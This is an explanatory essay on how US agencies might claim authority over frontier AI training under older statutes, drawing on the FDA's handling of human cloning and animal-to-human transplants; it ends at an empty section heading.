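# How regulators claim authority over frontier AI work that falls between existing statutes

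## What an agency needs before it can stop or license anything

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A developer produces one through a training run, a computation that can fill a large data centre for weeks, and then decides whether anyone outside the company may use it. No federal statute in the United States requires a developer to get permission for a training run or lets an official stop one. Several bills would create such powers. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) described a plan for a new federal department that would issue permits for work on advanced AI, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three other bills that would let the government block dangerous models. All were still proposals in early December 2026. Eleven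 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Until Congress acts, officials who want to control frontier AI must find the authority in an older law or ask companies to cooperate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, claimed authority over human cloning under drug and biological product laws written long before any mammal was cloned. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law against models made by the AI company Anthropic.

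### Where the power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. "An agency may not confer power upon itself," the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission wanted state regulators to adopt its depreciation schedules for telephone equipment, arguing that slower depreciation would discourage investment in the national network. The Commission's founding statute set a goal of rapid and efficient phone service, but another clause denied it authority over charges and practices for service within a state. The Court held that the general goal did not override this limit.

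The *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA), the 1946 U.S. law on how agencies make decisions, states the same principle as a prohibition. An agency may not impose a sanction, or issue a substantive rule or order, outside the jurisdiction that Congress has delegated to it. The act defines "sanction" broadly to include any prohibition or other condition "affecting the freedom of a person", and it counts a company as a person. An official command to switch off a training run would therefore be a sanction.

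A claim over a new technology starts from a statutory hook, meaning words in an existing law that the agency reads as covering it. The argument is then about whether those words do cover it. In 1971 two Indian tribes, several individuals and environmental groups complained that thermal power stations were operating without a licence from the Federal Power Commission. The Commission licensed hydroelectric works on rivers, and they argued that thermal stations needed licences too because they drew their cooling water from rivers. Justice Stewart (1975), writing for the Supreme Court, rejected the argument because Congress had created the licence for plants that make electricity from the force of the water. Judges have since become stricter about such readings. After *Loper Bright* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's view of an ambiguous statute, and under the major questions doctrine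 they expect clear authorisation for powers of vast economic or political significance.

### Four kinds of power

The mildest thing an agency can do is demand information. The recipient has to answer, but the demand alone doesn't let the agency close the business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has this power under section 6(b) of its statute. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the think tank LawAI, notes that the FTC can require companies to hand over confidential business information for an industry study without alleging wrongdoing.

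Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an official approves it. Applicants for a driving licence, for example, bear the burden of showing that they are competent before they may drive. Officials do not need evidence that a particular driver is dangerous, or even to know that the driver exists, because driving without a licence is already an offence. This is a large advantage when regulating a technology whose dangers are hard to see from outside.

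A halt order stops an activity already under way, as when a health inspector closes a restaurant kitchen. The official has to find out about the activity and usually has to give a reason. Halting is easiest where the activity is already licensed, because the agency can suspend the licence. The APA normally requires written notice and a chance to comply before a suspension, but it waives both where the licence holder acted wilfully or where public health, interest or safety requires speed. If the activity is unlicensed, the agency needs some other statute that authorises the order.

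A penalty punishes conduct that has already happened, though the prospect of one may deter others. Much of the FTC's authority is of this type. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh. The word "likely" lets the agency act before anyone is harmed, but it still has to identify a practice and the injury that practice is likely to cause consumers.

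### Rules, orders, guidance and requests

An agency can use any of these powers in forms that differ greatly in legal weight. A binding rule applies to everyone it describes. To make one, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and publishes the final text at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

An order decides one party's case and can bind that party immediately. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, issues a type of order called an "is informed" letter. On 26 August 2022, without a prior proposal or comment period, it sent one to the chip company Nvidia, which from that day needed a licence to export certain chips to China and Russia.

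Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law means or how it intends to use its discretion. Agencies can issue it without the comment procedure because, in principle, it binds nobody, though a company may follow it anyway to avoid provoking the agency. Critics say guidance lets agencies regulate while avoiding that procedure. Defenders cite empirical work suggesting that agencies do not use guidance to escape scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes both positions without resolving the dispute.

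A request creates no legal duty. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A company that declines may still worry about what the same officials could do with their other powers.

### When a court will hear a challenge

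Whether anyone can contest these measures depends on a handful of conditions, which the Congressional Research Service set out in *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025):

- **Final action:** the agency must have completed its decision-making, and rights, duties or other legal consequences must follow from the result.
- **Ripeness:** the dispute must be concrete enough for a judge to decide now, which it usually is once a company must either change its conduct or risk serious penalties.
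- **Standing:** the person suing must face a real and particular injury that the agency caused and that a ruling would probably cure.
- **Mootness:** the dispute must stay alive until judgment, so an agency that withdraws its order can often end the case, unless the court thinks it will do the same thing again.

A binding rule or a direct order usually meets the test of finality. Guidance sometimes does too, depending more on what happens to someone who disregards it than on what officials call it. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to review Environmental Protection Agency guidance that told staff to recommend limits in mining permits, because state authorities could ignore it and the agency could not base an enforcement action on it. The same court did review the agency's guidance on monitoring air pollution, despite a standard disclaimer that it was not binding, because state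 permitting authorities had to act on it and companies needing permits bore the consequences.

Courts mostly do not review an agency's requests, press releases or negotiating positions, and some have held that the last two are not "agency action." The president is not an "agency" under the APA, though presidential action can still be challenged on constitutional grounds. Congress can also limit review by statute. In 2018 it exempted export controls from the APA's review provisions, which leaves a company that receives a BIS letter with much narrower grounds to sue.

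The weaker the legal form an agency chooses, the harder it is to get a ruling on whether the agency had the power it claimed. A letter or public statement asserting jurisdiction over a new field can stand for years because nobody has a case to bring.

### The stages of frontier AI work

Frontier development begins with chips, which a company buys or rents by the tens of thousands. The company then trains a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for good answers. The purposes of this second stage listed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) include teaching the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing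 power can run the model.

The developer can then use the model inside the company, a stage that no longer looks like a short wait before launch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that increasingly help to build their own successors. The independent evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI is speeding up research at the company. Outsiders can check little of that assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Some of the strongest models may remain internal for a long time. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*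 (2026), charts that Anthropic published in December show three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model.

Release, if it happens, is the last step. The developer either sells access over the internet and keeps the weights private, or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Older federal laws mostly reach AI hardware and the spread of models, rather than the creation of models in between. LawAI sorted existing powers by these three stages and asked whether together they could support a full licensing system. Its short answer was "no". Export controls apply only when an item leaves the country or reaches a foreign national. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main emergency-powers statute for commerce, covers only transactions with a foreign interest. The FTC can act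 only against a practice in commerce that deceives or injures consumers. A company that runs a computation in its own building, on chips it already owns, may not have shipped or sold anything that would trigger these laws.

This is a common pattern in American regulation. The Natural Gas Act of 1938 gave the Federal Power Commission control over the interstate transport of gas and its sale for resale, but not over its production. When the Commission tried to stop a pipeline company from disposing of leases on about twelve percent of its gas reserves, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that it could not, because gas still in the ground was part of production. One reason for the pattern is that Congress legislates largely through its constitutional power over interstate and foreign commerce, so drafters look for a sale or a border crossing to regulate. Another is that most products harm strangers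 only after they leave the factory.

Congress can give regulators broader authority. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, bars anyone from operating a nuclear reactor without a licence, even if the reactor never supplies a customer. No equivalent licence requirement exists for AI training runs.

### A test case

Suppose a US company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations in a data centre in Texas. Some of its researchers are foreign nationals. The company intends to use the model only internally.

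California's *SB 53* (2025), a transparency law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips reach that total in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An official who learned of the run on its first day could not stop it with an ordinary rule, because the run would finish before the rule took effect. Only an order, or a licensing requirement already in force, would be quick enough.

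The threshold is an imperfect marker of the frontier. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less computing to train than the threshold. That matters a good deal for laws like California's, but much less for the older federal statutes, none of which depends on the amount of computing used.

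The other details remove the usual grounds for regulation, with one exception. Internal use means there is no customer and no public release. The Texas site keeps the computation on private premises within one state. The foreign researchers leave one ground in place, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). For each power officials have used or proposed, from export control to consumer protection, the question is whether it would let them license this run before it starts or halt it before it ends.

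## How the FDA claimed human cloning

In January 1998 the acting head of the FDA announced that trying to clone a human being in the United States without the agency's approval would break federal law. Congress had passed no law on cloning, and the agency never issued a rule applying its older statutes to cloning. The claim still had most of the effect of a ban. Like an official trying to regulate the training run in Texas, the agency wanted to control privately funded work before anyone outside had bought or used the result.

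The procedure at issue was somatic cell nuclear transfer. A scientist removes the nucleus from an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell, and makes the egg start dividing. If the embryo is carried to term, the child is almost an exact genetic copy of whoever supplied the body cell. In February 1997 a Scottish team announced that it had produced a sheep, Dolly, this way after 276 failed attempts.

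### Groundwork in cell therapy

The FDA laid the legal groundwork before Dolly was born. In *Application of Current Statutory Authorities to Human Somatic Cell Therapy Products* (1993), it told the makers of new cell and gene treatments that laws enacted before such treatments existed were broad enough to cover them. If a company altered human cells outside the body and gave them to patients to treat disease, the FDA would regard the cells as both a biological product and a drug. The company would need an investigational new drug application (IND) before testing them on anyone. An IND describes the planned trial and the evidence on its safety, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

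The FDA had not required approval for ordinary bone marrow transplants, but it treated marrow cells as a manufactured product once a laboratory expanded or activated them.

Five days after the news of Dolly, the FDA announced a wider plan, the *Proposed Approach to Regulation of Cellular and Tissue-Based Products* (1997). Its strictest tier, quoted in Price's *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?* (1998), required approval before sale for cells that a laboratory had manipulated extensively or that doctors used for something other than their normal function. This description fitted cloning fairly well, though the FDA almost certainly didn't write the plan in response to Dolly.

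### January 1998

President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning in March 1997 and asked private researchers to hold off voluntarily. In June his bioethics commission recommended a statutory ban. None of this legally bound privately funded researchers. In early January 1998 newspapers reported that Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, intended to clone human beings. He hoped to raise $2 million to set up a for-profit centre for infertile couples.

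The FDA first claimed authority over human cloning on a radio talk show on 12 January, according to Javitt and Hudson's *Regulating (for the Benefit of) Future Persons*. Acting commissioner Michael Friedman told a Washington interviewer that cloning was an "investigational technology" for which a researcher would have to file an application. Going ahead without one, he said, would be "a matter of breaking the law."

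The next day the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), a trade association, wrote to the health secretary, Donna Shalala, asking her to assert this authority. BIO's president, Carl Feldbaum, argued that Seed's plan went far beyond "minimal manipulation" of cells, because replacing the nucleus changed the egg's original function. Feldbaum told the reporter Lisa Seachrist that he hoped for "a bit of breathing room before Congress starts in earnest." Biotechnology companies feared that Congress would outlaw the laboratory technique, which researchers hoped to use to grow replacement tissue. The radio interview shows that the FDA already held this view when BIO's letter arrived, although Price presents the agency's announcement as agreement with BIO.

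By 20 January Friedman had taken the claim further. Government Executive's *FDA to Regulate Cloning*, a summary of the Washington Post's story, reported that the agency would take legal action against anyone who tried cloning without its approval. People inside and outside the FDA told the Post that the announcement might take some pressure off Congress.

### The letters

On 10 February 1998, FDA deputy commissioner Sharon Smith Holston stated the agency's position in a letter to Senator Edward Kennedy, which Price reproduces. She wrote that the agency "already has jurisdiction" over cloning experiments under the drug and public health statutes, that research could proceed only with an IND in effect, and that the agency would not permit it while major safety questions remained. She conceded that this authority did not settle whether the country should prohibit cloning altogether.

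In October the agency sent nearly the same text to institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. In the FDA's *Letter about Human Cloning* (1998), associate commissioner Stuart Nightingale told them that until an applicant had addressed the safety questions, "FDA would not permit any such investigation to proceed." Writing to the boards was shrewd because FDA regulations require a board's approval before a trial begins, so the agency could block most respectable attempts without dealing directly with a would-be cloner.

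In March 2001, after new reports that groups planned to clone a baby, Kathryn Zoon, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, repeated the agency's claim of authority over human cloning in its *Letter to Associations* (2001). In her next letter, on 6 July (FDA, 2001), she extended the claim to human cells used in any therapy that involves transferring genetic material "by means other than the union of gamete nuclei", that is, other than by egg and sperm joining. Her examples included nuclei for cloning and fluid from donor eggs, which some fertility clinics were already using on patients.

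### The argument

None of these letters identified the words that made cloning the FDA's business. Zoon (2001), testifying to a House subcommittee on the day of the March letter, came closest by pointing back to the 1993 notice. Put together, the agency's statements amount to this:

1. A cloned embryo, or the altered cell from which it grows, is a "drug" or a "biological product". The drug statute covers "articles" intended for use against disease, and also articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body of man". A biological product is a virus, serum, vaccine, blood product or "analogous product" that is "applicable to the prevention, treatment, or cure" of disease.
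2. Nobody may test a new drug or biological product on people unless an IND "is in effect".
3. The FDA may impose a "clinical hold", an order that a trial may not proceed, if its subjects would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
4. Cloning raises major safety questions that nobody has answered, so any application would meet a hold.

Javitt and Hudson wrote in FDLI Update (2004) that "FDA, in effect, has banned human reproductive cloning." Requiring investigational new drug applications (INDs) and imposing clinical holds are ordinary drug regulation. Nearly all the dispute is about calling the embryo a drug and what the agency could do if someone answered the safety questions.

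Richard Merrill, a law professor and former FDA chief counsel, gave the most careful account of where the FDA's authority over cloning would have to come from. In January 2003 testimony, which appears in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Biotechnology and Public Policy* (2003), he argued that only section 505(i) of the drug statute could support the claim. The statute forbids distributing a new drug that the FDA has not approved, and section 505(i) lets the agency exempt clinical trials from that prohibition. On this view, the FDA was declining to exempt cloning from an existing prohibition, backed by criminal penalties, so it needed no separate power to halt cloning.

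But the prohibition applies only to drugs, so the FDA's claim over cloning holds only if the product involved is a drug. The separate law on biological products doesn't remove this condition. Javitt and Hudson explain that the FDA's authority to demand INDs for biological products also comes from the drug statute, so those products must meet the definition of a drug too.

### Whether a cloned embryo is a drug

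A drug has to be an "article". Price took the word in its dictionary sense, a piece of goods, and argued that the only article involved in cloning was the embryo. But if a cloned embryo is an article, so is every other embryo, "whether created by passion or the petri dish", and the FDA would have the power to approve all human reproduction in advance. Nothing in the statute's history suggested that Congress intended this. Price also pointed out that when Congress held hearings in the late 1980s on the poor success rates of fertility clinics, nobody there suggested that the FDA already had authority over the clinics or over in vitro fertilisation (IVF). When Congress passed a law in 1992 requiring clinics to publish their results, it put a different agency in charge.

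Javitt and Hudson replied, in effect, that Price had misidentified the product, which they took to be the transferred nucleus and the genetic material inside it. The FDA had claimed authority over gene therapy since 1984, and the product in gene therapy is the DNA and whatever carries it into the cell. Gene therapy changes part of a genome, while cloning replaces all of it. Ordinary conception and standard IVF fall outside this reading because egg and sperm combine without anyone transferring a nucleus.

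This is a good answer to the charge that the FDA would be licensing parenthood, and the July 2001 letter draws the boundary in the same place. It is weaker as a reading of the statute, because the boundary comes from the agency's own definition of gene therapy, which a judge would not have to accept as the meaning of "drug". The FDA offered a stranger defence on its website, where *Use of Cloning Technology to Clone a Human Being* said that nuclear transfer "is not reproduction since a sperm cannot be used with the technique". Javitt and Hudson asked what the resulting child would then be.

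To meet the definition, an article must also be intended for a purpose it covers. For the half concerning disease, Price relied on *Ova II*, a 1975 decision about pregnancy test kits in which a federal judge held that pregnancy is not a disease. By that reasoning, an embryo meant to become a child does not treat a disease, though one meant to supply heart tissue for a patient might well count. On Price's reading, the FDA could regulate cloning for spare tissue but not cloning for babies, "the exact opposite of what most people want."

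The FDA replied to this objection but never published its reply as a formal analysis. *FDA Authority to Restrict Cloning Debatable*, California Healthline's May 2001 summary of a Washington Post report, gave the agency's position that cloned embryos are biological products for treating infertility. Price had asked whether pregnancy was a disease but said little about whether infertility was one, even though Seed's intended customers were infertile couples. The biological-products law also became more favourable to the agency. The version Price analysed covered "diseases or injuries of man", while the version in Javitt and Hudson covers a "disease or condition of human beings".

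The 1993 notice defined cell therapy products as altered cells "to be administered to humans and applicable to" the treatment of disease or injury. In testimony to the House subcommittee, Zoon quoted this definition but ended the quotation, with an ellipsis, after "administered to humans". This omitted the treatment requirement, which would have been the hardest part of the definition to apply to a cloned embryo.

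### Whose body

Under the other half of the drug definition, an article is a drug if someone intends it to affect the structure or function of the body, whether or not a disease is involved. This was probably the FDA's best basis for its claim, but the agency had never said whether the body in question belonged to the woman who carries the embryo or to the clone who grows from it. Merrill thought that Congress most likely had in mind a person who already exists.

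If the recipient is the woman, the words fit easily enough, since pregnancy changes her body. The Post attributed this theory to the FDA in 2001. Price objected that nobody implants an embryo for the purpose of altering its mother. The theory would also cover every IVF embryo, but not an embryo growing in an artificial womb. The FDA was also concerned about the child. Friedman had talked on the radio about "the kind of birth defects that a developing child might run the risk of."

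Javitt and Hudson therefore based their case on the risk to the child. Their main evidence was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors outside the United States gave to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It did the women no apparent harm, but by 1962 an estimated 3,500 to 5,000 babies had been born with malformed limbs. Congress responded that year by requiring manufacturers to prove new drugs safe and effective before sale. Javitt and Hudson argued that Congress must have meant "safe" to include people not yet born, because otherwise the law would not have covered the kind of harm that prompted it. They added that since 1979 the FDA has required drug labels to describe risks to a fetus, and that its reviews of IVF equipment considered whether damaged embryos might lead to birth defects.

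The history shows that the FDA may consider harm to a future child when it judges a drug, but not quite that an effect on a future child's body is enough to make something a drug. The law already applied to thalidomide because living women took it, regardless of its effects on their babies. The IVF equipment is a closer precedent because some of it, such as laboratory dishes, touches only eggs and embryos. Javitt and Hudson acknowledged that the agency's past practice didn't prove it had legal authority, only that nobody had challenged the assumption that it did.

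Other lawyers and politicians were more critical of the theory. Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired the House committee that questioned Zoon, called the claim "tenuous", according to BioCentury's *Congress considering cloning legislation*. Price, who by 2001 was using the name Elizabeth Foley, told the Post it was "undefendable". But Zoon said the agency was "very confident". Merrill called the claim "something of a stretch, but maybe not an illegitimate stretch", which seems about right for the law as it stood in 2003.

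Merrill's assessment of the FDA's claim is probably too generous now. He doubted that a court would defer to the FDA's reading, because the agency had announced its position in interviews and letters. He thought it should have published its reasoning in the Federal Register and invited comments. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would not defer even if it had done so, and a challenger could also argue that power over human reproduction is a major question.

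### Doctors, state lines and laboratories

A fertility specialist could object that this is medicine rather than manufacturing. The FDA has no authority over how doctors practise. According to Merrill, its jurisdiction is over products, and it can regulate activities such as clinical trials only through that jurisdiction. The agency's answer, which follows from the bone marrow example, is that a doctor who changes cells enough has made a product, even if the doctor uses it on a patient in the same building. Clinics selling stem-cell treatments later raised the objection in court, and federal appeals courts rejected it.

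The drug law also requires a connection with interstate commerce, which is easy to establish. In its 1993 notice, the FDA counted a patient carrying a treatment home to another state. For one type of violation, it was enough that a single component had crossed a state line. No sale is needed. Merrill said that a researcher meets the requirement by mailing material to a colleague at a university in another state, if the material is a drug. More fundamentally, Price questioned whether Congress's power over commerce extends to procreation at all.

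A more serious limit was that the FDA claimed authority only over clinical research, which involves human subjects. That excludes making a cloned embryo and studying it in the laboratory. Price warned that stretching the law to cover "pure" research might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, and the agency has never claimed authority over such research. The FDA's *Therapeutic Cloning and Genome Modification*, a web page that is still online, describes nuclear transfer as legal in the United States because federal law has not addressed it, and states that clinical research using the technique requires an IND. An equivalent power over AI would cover release but not training or internal use.

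### Safety and nothing else

In a 1997 ABC News poll that Price cites, 82 percent of respondents thought cloning humans would be morally wrong. Most Americans who opposed cloning did so for reasons other than its being experimental, and the FDA could not act on moral objections. Zoon told the House subcommittee that the agency's role was "a scientific one". According to Merrill, Zoon said no when asked whether she would still withhold approval from a project that raised no safety or effectiveness questions. The agency could consider whether participants had given informed consent, but if cloning ever became safe, it would have to let the research go ahead.

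The FDA's claim bothered people on both sides. Richard Armey, the House majority leader, called it "morally obtuse" to regulate cloning like a drug when the real issue was the creation of human life. Henry Miller, a Hoover Institution fellow who had run the FDA's biotechnology office, argued in the opinion piece *On human cloning, federal regulators go too far* (2001) that the agency was claiming too much power. The limit on the FDA's authority never mattered in practice, because most cloned animal embryos died before birth, many surviving animals had health problems, and no applicant came forward with evidence that humans would do better.

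### What the claim achieved

No court had ruled on the FDA's authority over cloning when Merrill testified, and none appears to have done so since. The people with the best grounds to sue had reasons not to. The biotechnology industry had asked the FDA to claim authority. A scientist working for Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian sect, was reluctant to take the agency to court, and Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility researcher who wanted to clone a child, worked abroad. A challenger would have had to apply to the FDA and be refused, or go ahead and risk prosecution, to defend a practice that almost everyone condemned.

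Opponents of quick legislation used the FDA's claim to argue that Congress should wait. Seachrist reported that BIO wrote to every member of Congress on 28 January 1998, citing the FDA's jurisdiction as a reason to avoid hasty legislation. Two weeks later the Senate voted on whether to take up a Republican bill to ban creating human embryos by nuclear transfer. Senator Dianne Feinstein told colleagues that morning, "The FDA has exercised jurisdiction to prevent it" (*Human Cloning Prohibition Act*, Congressional Record, 1998). Kennedy and Senator Richard Durbin made the same point. The motion failed by 42 votes to 54.

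The FDA's letter probably did not decide that vote. Two Republicans who opposed their own party's bill, Connie Mack and Strom Thurmond, talked about relatives with cancer and diabetes and about the lack of hearings. Neither mentioned the FDA. The underlying dispute was over embryos. Anti-abortion groups wanted to ban creating them by cloning, scientists and patient groups would accept only a ban on implanting them, and Congress never found a text that satisfied both sides. The FDA's claim made this deadlock easier to accept.

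The July 2001 letter affected more people, because it reached doctors who were already treating patients. In cytoplasm transfer, also called ooplasm transfer, an embryologist injects fluid from a healthy donor egg into the egg of a woman whose embryos keep failing. The fluid contains mitochondria, which carry a little DNA, so a child can inherit genetic material from three people. By the time of the letter, the technique had led to 16 births, according to California Healthline's *FDA to Regulate Gene-Manipulating Fertility Treatments*. Two fetuses had Turner's syndrome, a genetic disorder, and doctors did not know whether the procedure had caused it. In the letter, the FDA told six fertility centres that they needed an IND, and Javitt and Hudson concluded that this had halted the procedure. An FDA advisory committee discussed the procedure in public in May 2002, but the agency still wanted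 more preclinical work before allowing any trials (Center for Genetics and Society, *FDA acknowledges dangers of "de facto germline gene transfer" in fertility treatment*).

The FDA did not extend this treatment to IVF in general, and Merrill offered a practical explanation. Once the agency calls something a new drug, every unapproved use immediately becomes illegal. In the 1970s officials declined to classify all contraceptive coils as drugs, because that would have outlawed every coil on sale and left the women who had them carrying illegal drugs. Nobody was cloning people, so the FDA could claim cloning without disrupting anything. Cytoplasm transfer was in use, but at only a handful of clinics. It is much easier to assert such a sudden licensing power over a technology that few people depend on.

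Congress built on the FDA's position without confirming it. In 2014 and 2015 the agency was considering mitochondrial replacement, in which a doctor moves a mother's nuclear DNA into a donor egg so that her child does not inherit a mitochondrial disease. It asked the Institute of Medicine for advice on the ethics. The institute's February 2016 report found the technique permissible under certain conditions, one of which was to begin with male embryos, which could not pass the change on. But Congress had already added a rider to the December 2015 spending act that forbids the FDA to use its funds even to acknowledge an application for research that intentionally creates or alters a human embryo to include a heritable genetic modification. The law treats any such application as never received, so the 30-day clock cannot start. Congress has renewed the rider in later spending acts, and the restriction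 would lapse if Congress stopped renewing it.

The rider blocks this research only if the research needs an IND. Congress therefore took for granted the kind of jurisdiction that the FDA had been asserting since 1998. A court might see some sign of approval in that, although nothing in the rider makes an embryo a drug. The rider also stops the FDA from considering safety, the one question it had said it was competent to decide, so even an applicant with excellent safety data would now get no answer.

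## How the FDA brought animal-to-human transplants under licence

While the FDA was claiming authority over human cloning, it was using the same drug and biological-product laws to claim authority over xenotransplantation, the transfer of living animal cells, tissues or organs into people. The cloning claim only ever stopped people from attempting it, but the xenotransplantation claim grew into a working licensing system. Companies applied to run trials, the agency allowed some and stopped others, and hardly anyone disputed its right to do so.

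Researchers turned to animals because human organs are scarce. Around 2001, 13 patients a day were dying in the United States while waiting for a transplant, according to the US Public Health Service's *PHS Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2001). The guideline's definition of xenotransplantation also covers human blood or cells that touch living animal cells outside the body and then go into a patient. For example, a doctor might run a patient's blood through a pig's liver to keep the patient alive until a human liver becomes available.

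### A danger to bystanders

Most medical experiments endanger only the people who take part, but a transplant from an animal could in principle start an epidemic. The operation puts animal tissue past the skin and other barriers that normally keep infections out, and the patient takes drugs that weaken the immune system to prevent rejection. A virus that is harmless in the animal might adapt to the patient and spread to relatives, nurses and strangers. HIV was the obvious warning, because it descends from viruses that infected chimpanzees and monkeys, and it spread among people for years before anyone identified it.

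The ordinary rules on research gave bystanders little protection. The Institute of Medicine's *Xenotransplantation* (1996) noted that researchers had no legal duty to get consent from people in contact with a patient, or even to tell them about the experiment. The hospital committees that approve research did not normally assess risks to those people. The institute's committee still split over whether the field needed special regulation. Some members pointed out that other research, including work on transplants between humans, also carried substantial risks.

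### Baboon marrow

For decades the medical profession was the main restraint on animal-to-human transplants. In 1963 and 1964 a team at Tulane University transplanted chimpanzee kidneys into six patients, one of whom lived for nine months. About 20 people had received animal organs by 1974. Because few survived for long and dialysis had become available, American transplant doctors adopted a voluntary moratorium. In the 1980s an infant known as Baby Fae lived for four weeks with a baboon's heart, and nobody tried to transplant another whole animal organ for eight years.

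By 1995 researchers were asking the FDA for permission before attempting such transplants. Suzanne Ildstad of the University of Pittsburgh and Steven Deeks of the University of California, San Francisco, wanted to give baboon bone marrow to a patient with advanced AIDS. Baboon marrow cells resist HIV, so the graft might rebuild the patient's immune system. They filed an investigational new drug application (IND), and the FDA put it on hold. In July the agency called a public hearing, where officials from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned about diseases crossing between species.

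The FDA lifted the hold, with conditions, less than two weeks later. According to the trade publication BioWorld, the researchers had to make a good-faith search for a baboon free of foamy virus, a retrovirus common in primates, and give further assurances about protecting health workers and other patients. The agency would consider more transplants only after seeing evidence that the baboon screening tests worked.

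Jeff Getty, an AIDS activist from Oakland, received the baboon marrow on 14 December 1995. It did not take, although his health improved for a time, according to Relias Media's *Baboon marrow patient shows no sign of infection*. The procedure still set a useful precedent for the FDA, because two academic researchers had applied for permission, waited for it and accepted conditions before the government had published any guideline on xenotransplantation. The agency could rely partly on its 1993 notice on cell therapy, which had included altered cells from other species.

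Companies readily went along. Nextran, which had just won permission to test livers from genetically altered pigs as a stopgap for patients awaiting human livers, praised the baboon decision. Its head of research told BioWorld that the FDA had "asked the right questions of the investigators."

### The hold on pig trials

In September 1996 the FDA and its sister health agencies published a draft guideline on infection, which drew more than 140 written comments. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons called it an unnecessary intrusion into transplant surgery. Surgeons had some reason to object, because transplanting a human kidney does not require an investigational new drug application (IND). Some companies, by contrast, thought the draft left too much to local hospital committees and wanted the FDA to oversee trials nationally.

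Then researchers in London found that retroviruses from pig tissue could infect human cells in the laboratory. These viruses sit in the DNA of the pig's own cells, so raising the animals in clean conditions does not get rid of them. On 16 October 1997 the FDA put every trial using pig tissue on hold. To resume, a company had to develop tests for infectious virus in its product and its patients, and explain the finding in its consent forms. Seachrist reported that FDA deputy commissioner Mary Pendergast told an advisory meeting that December, "If we over-regulate unnecessarily, we slow down the progress of this technology."

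Some trials restarted in 1998. Scientists later tested 160 people who had been treated with living pig tissue up to 12 years earlier, and found no evidence that the virus had passed to any of them.

This order halted a whole branch of research, and the FDA needed no new rule to issue it. Every lawful trial already required an investigational new drug application (IND), so the agency knew who was running each trial and could write to every sponsor.

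### Primates and the final guideline

The FDA was stricter about primate tissue. In guidance announced in April 1999, *Public Health Issues Posed by the Use of Nonhuman Primate Xenografts*, it told researchers not to submit trials using such tissue until more was known about the risks. It would place a clinical hold on any application that failed to address them. The FDA explained that baboons' similarity to humans makes their organs more likely to work in a patient, but also makes it easier for their viruses to infect the patient. Many captive primates were only a generation or two from the wild, and breeders could not guarantee that the animals were free of dangerous infections.

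The agency put this guidance into effect immediately and invited comments afterwards. The guidance was not legally binding, and researchers could still submit applications. But the FDA would decide whether to impose the hold, so few would have seen much point in applying. BioCentury's *Xenotransplant safety* (1999) reported that the agency had "effectively put a hold" on primate trials. The article predicted little direct effect on most companies, because they were working with pigs. Some commercial sponsors had opposed using primates.

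The Public Health Service issued the final guideline in January 2001. It recommended that source animals come from closed, monitored herds, that patients accept long-term or lifelong surveillance, and that sponsors keep health records and biological specimens for 50 years. It also recommended that sponsors offer counselling to patients' families and close contacts, which partly filled the gap the Institute of Medicine had identified.

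The guideline classified living animal cells, tissues and organs for transplant as biological products, or as combination products with a biological component, so trials of them needed investigational new drug applications (INDs). By its own terms, the guideline was not binding. The duty to apply came from the statutes and the existing IND regulations. Kathryn Zoon of the FDA had told a public workshop the same thing three years earlier.

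The statutory argument is far easier to make here than for cloning, because a pig kidney is a physical object that treats a disease, and it is clear whose body it is meant to affect. It is harder to explain how a law about the safety of trial subjects lets the FDA protect people around the patient from infection. The patient would be the first person infected, so an application with too little information on infection also fails to show that the trial is safe for its subject. The guideline cited a second source of authority, the part of the Public Health Service Act that deals with communicable diseases.

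### The fight over the records

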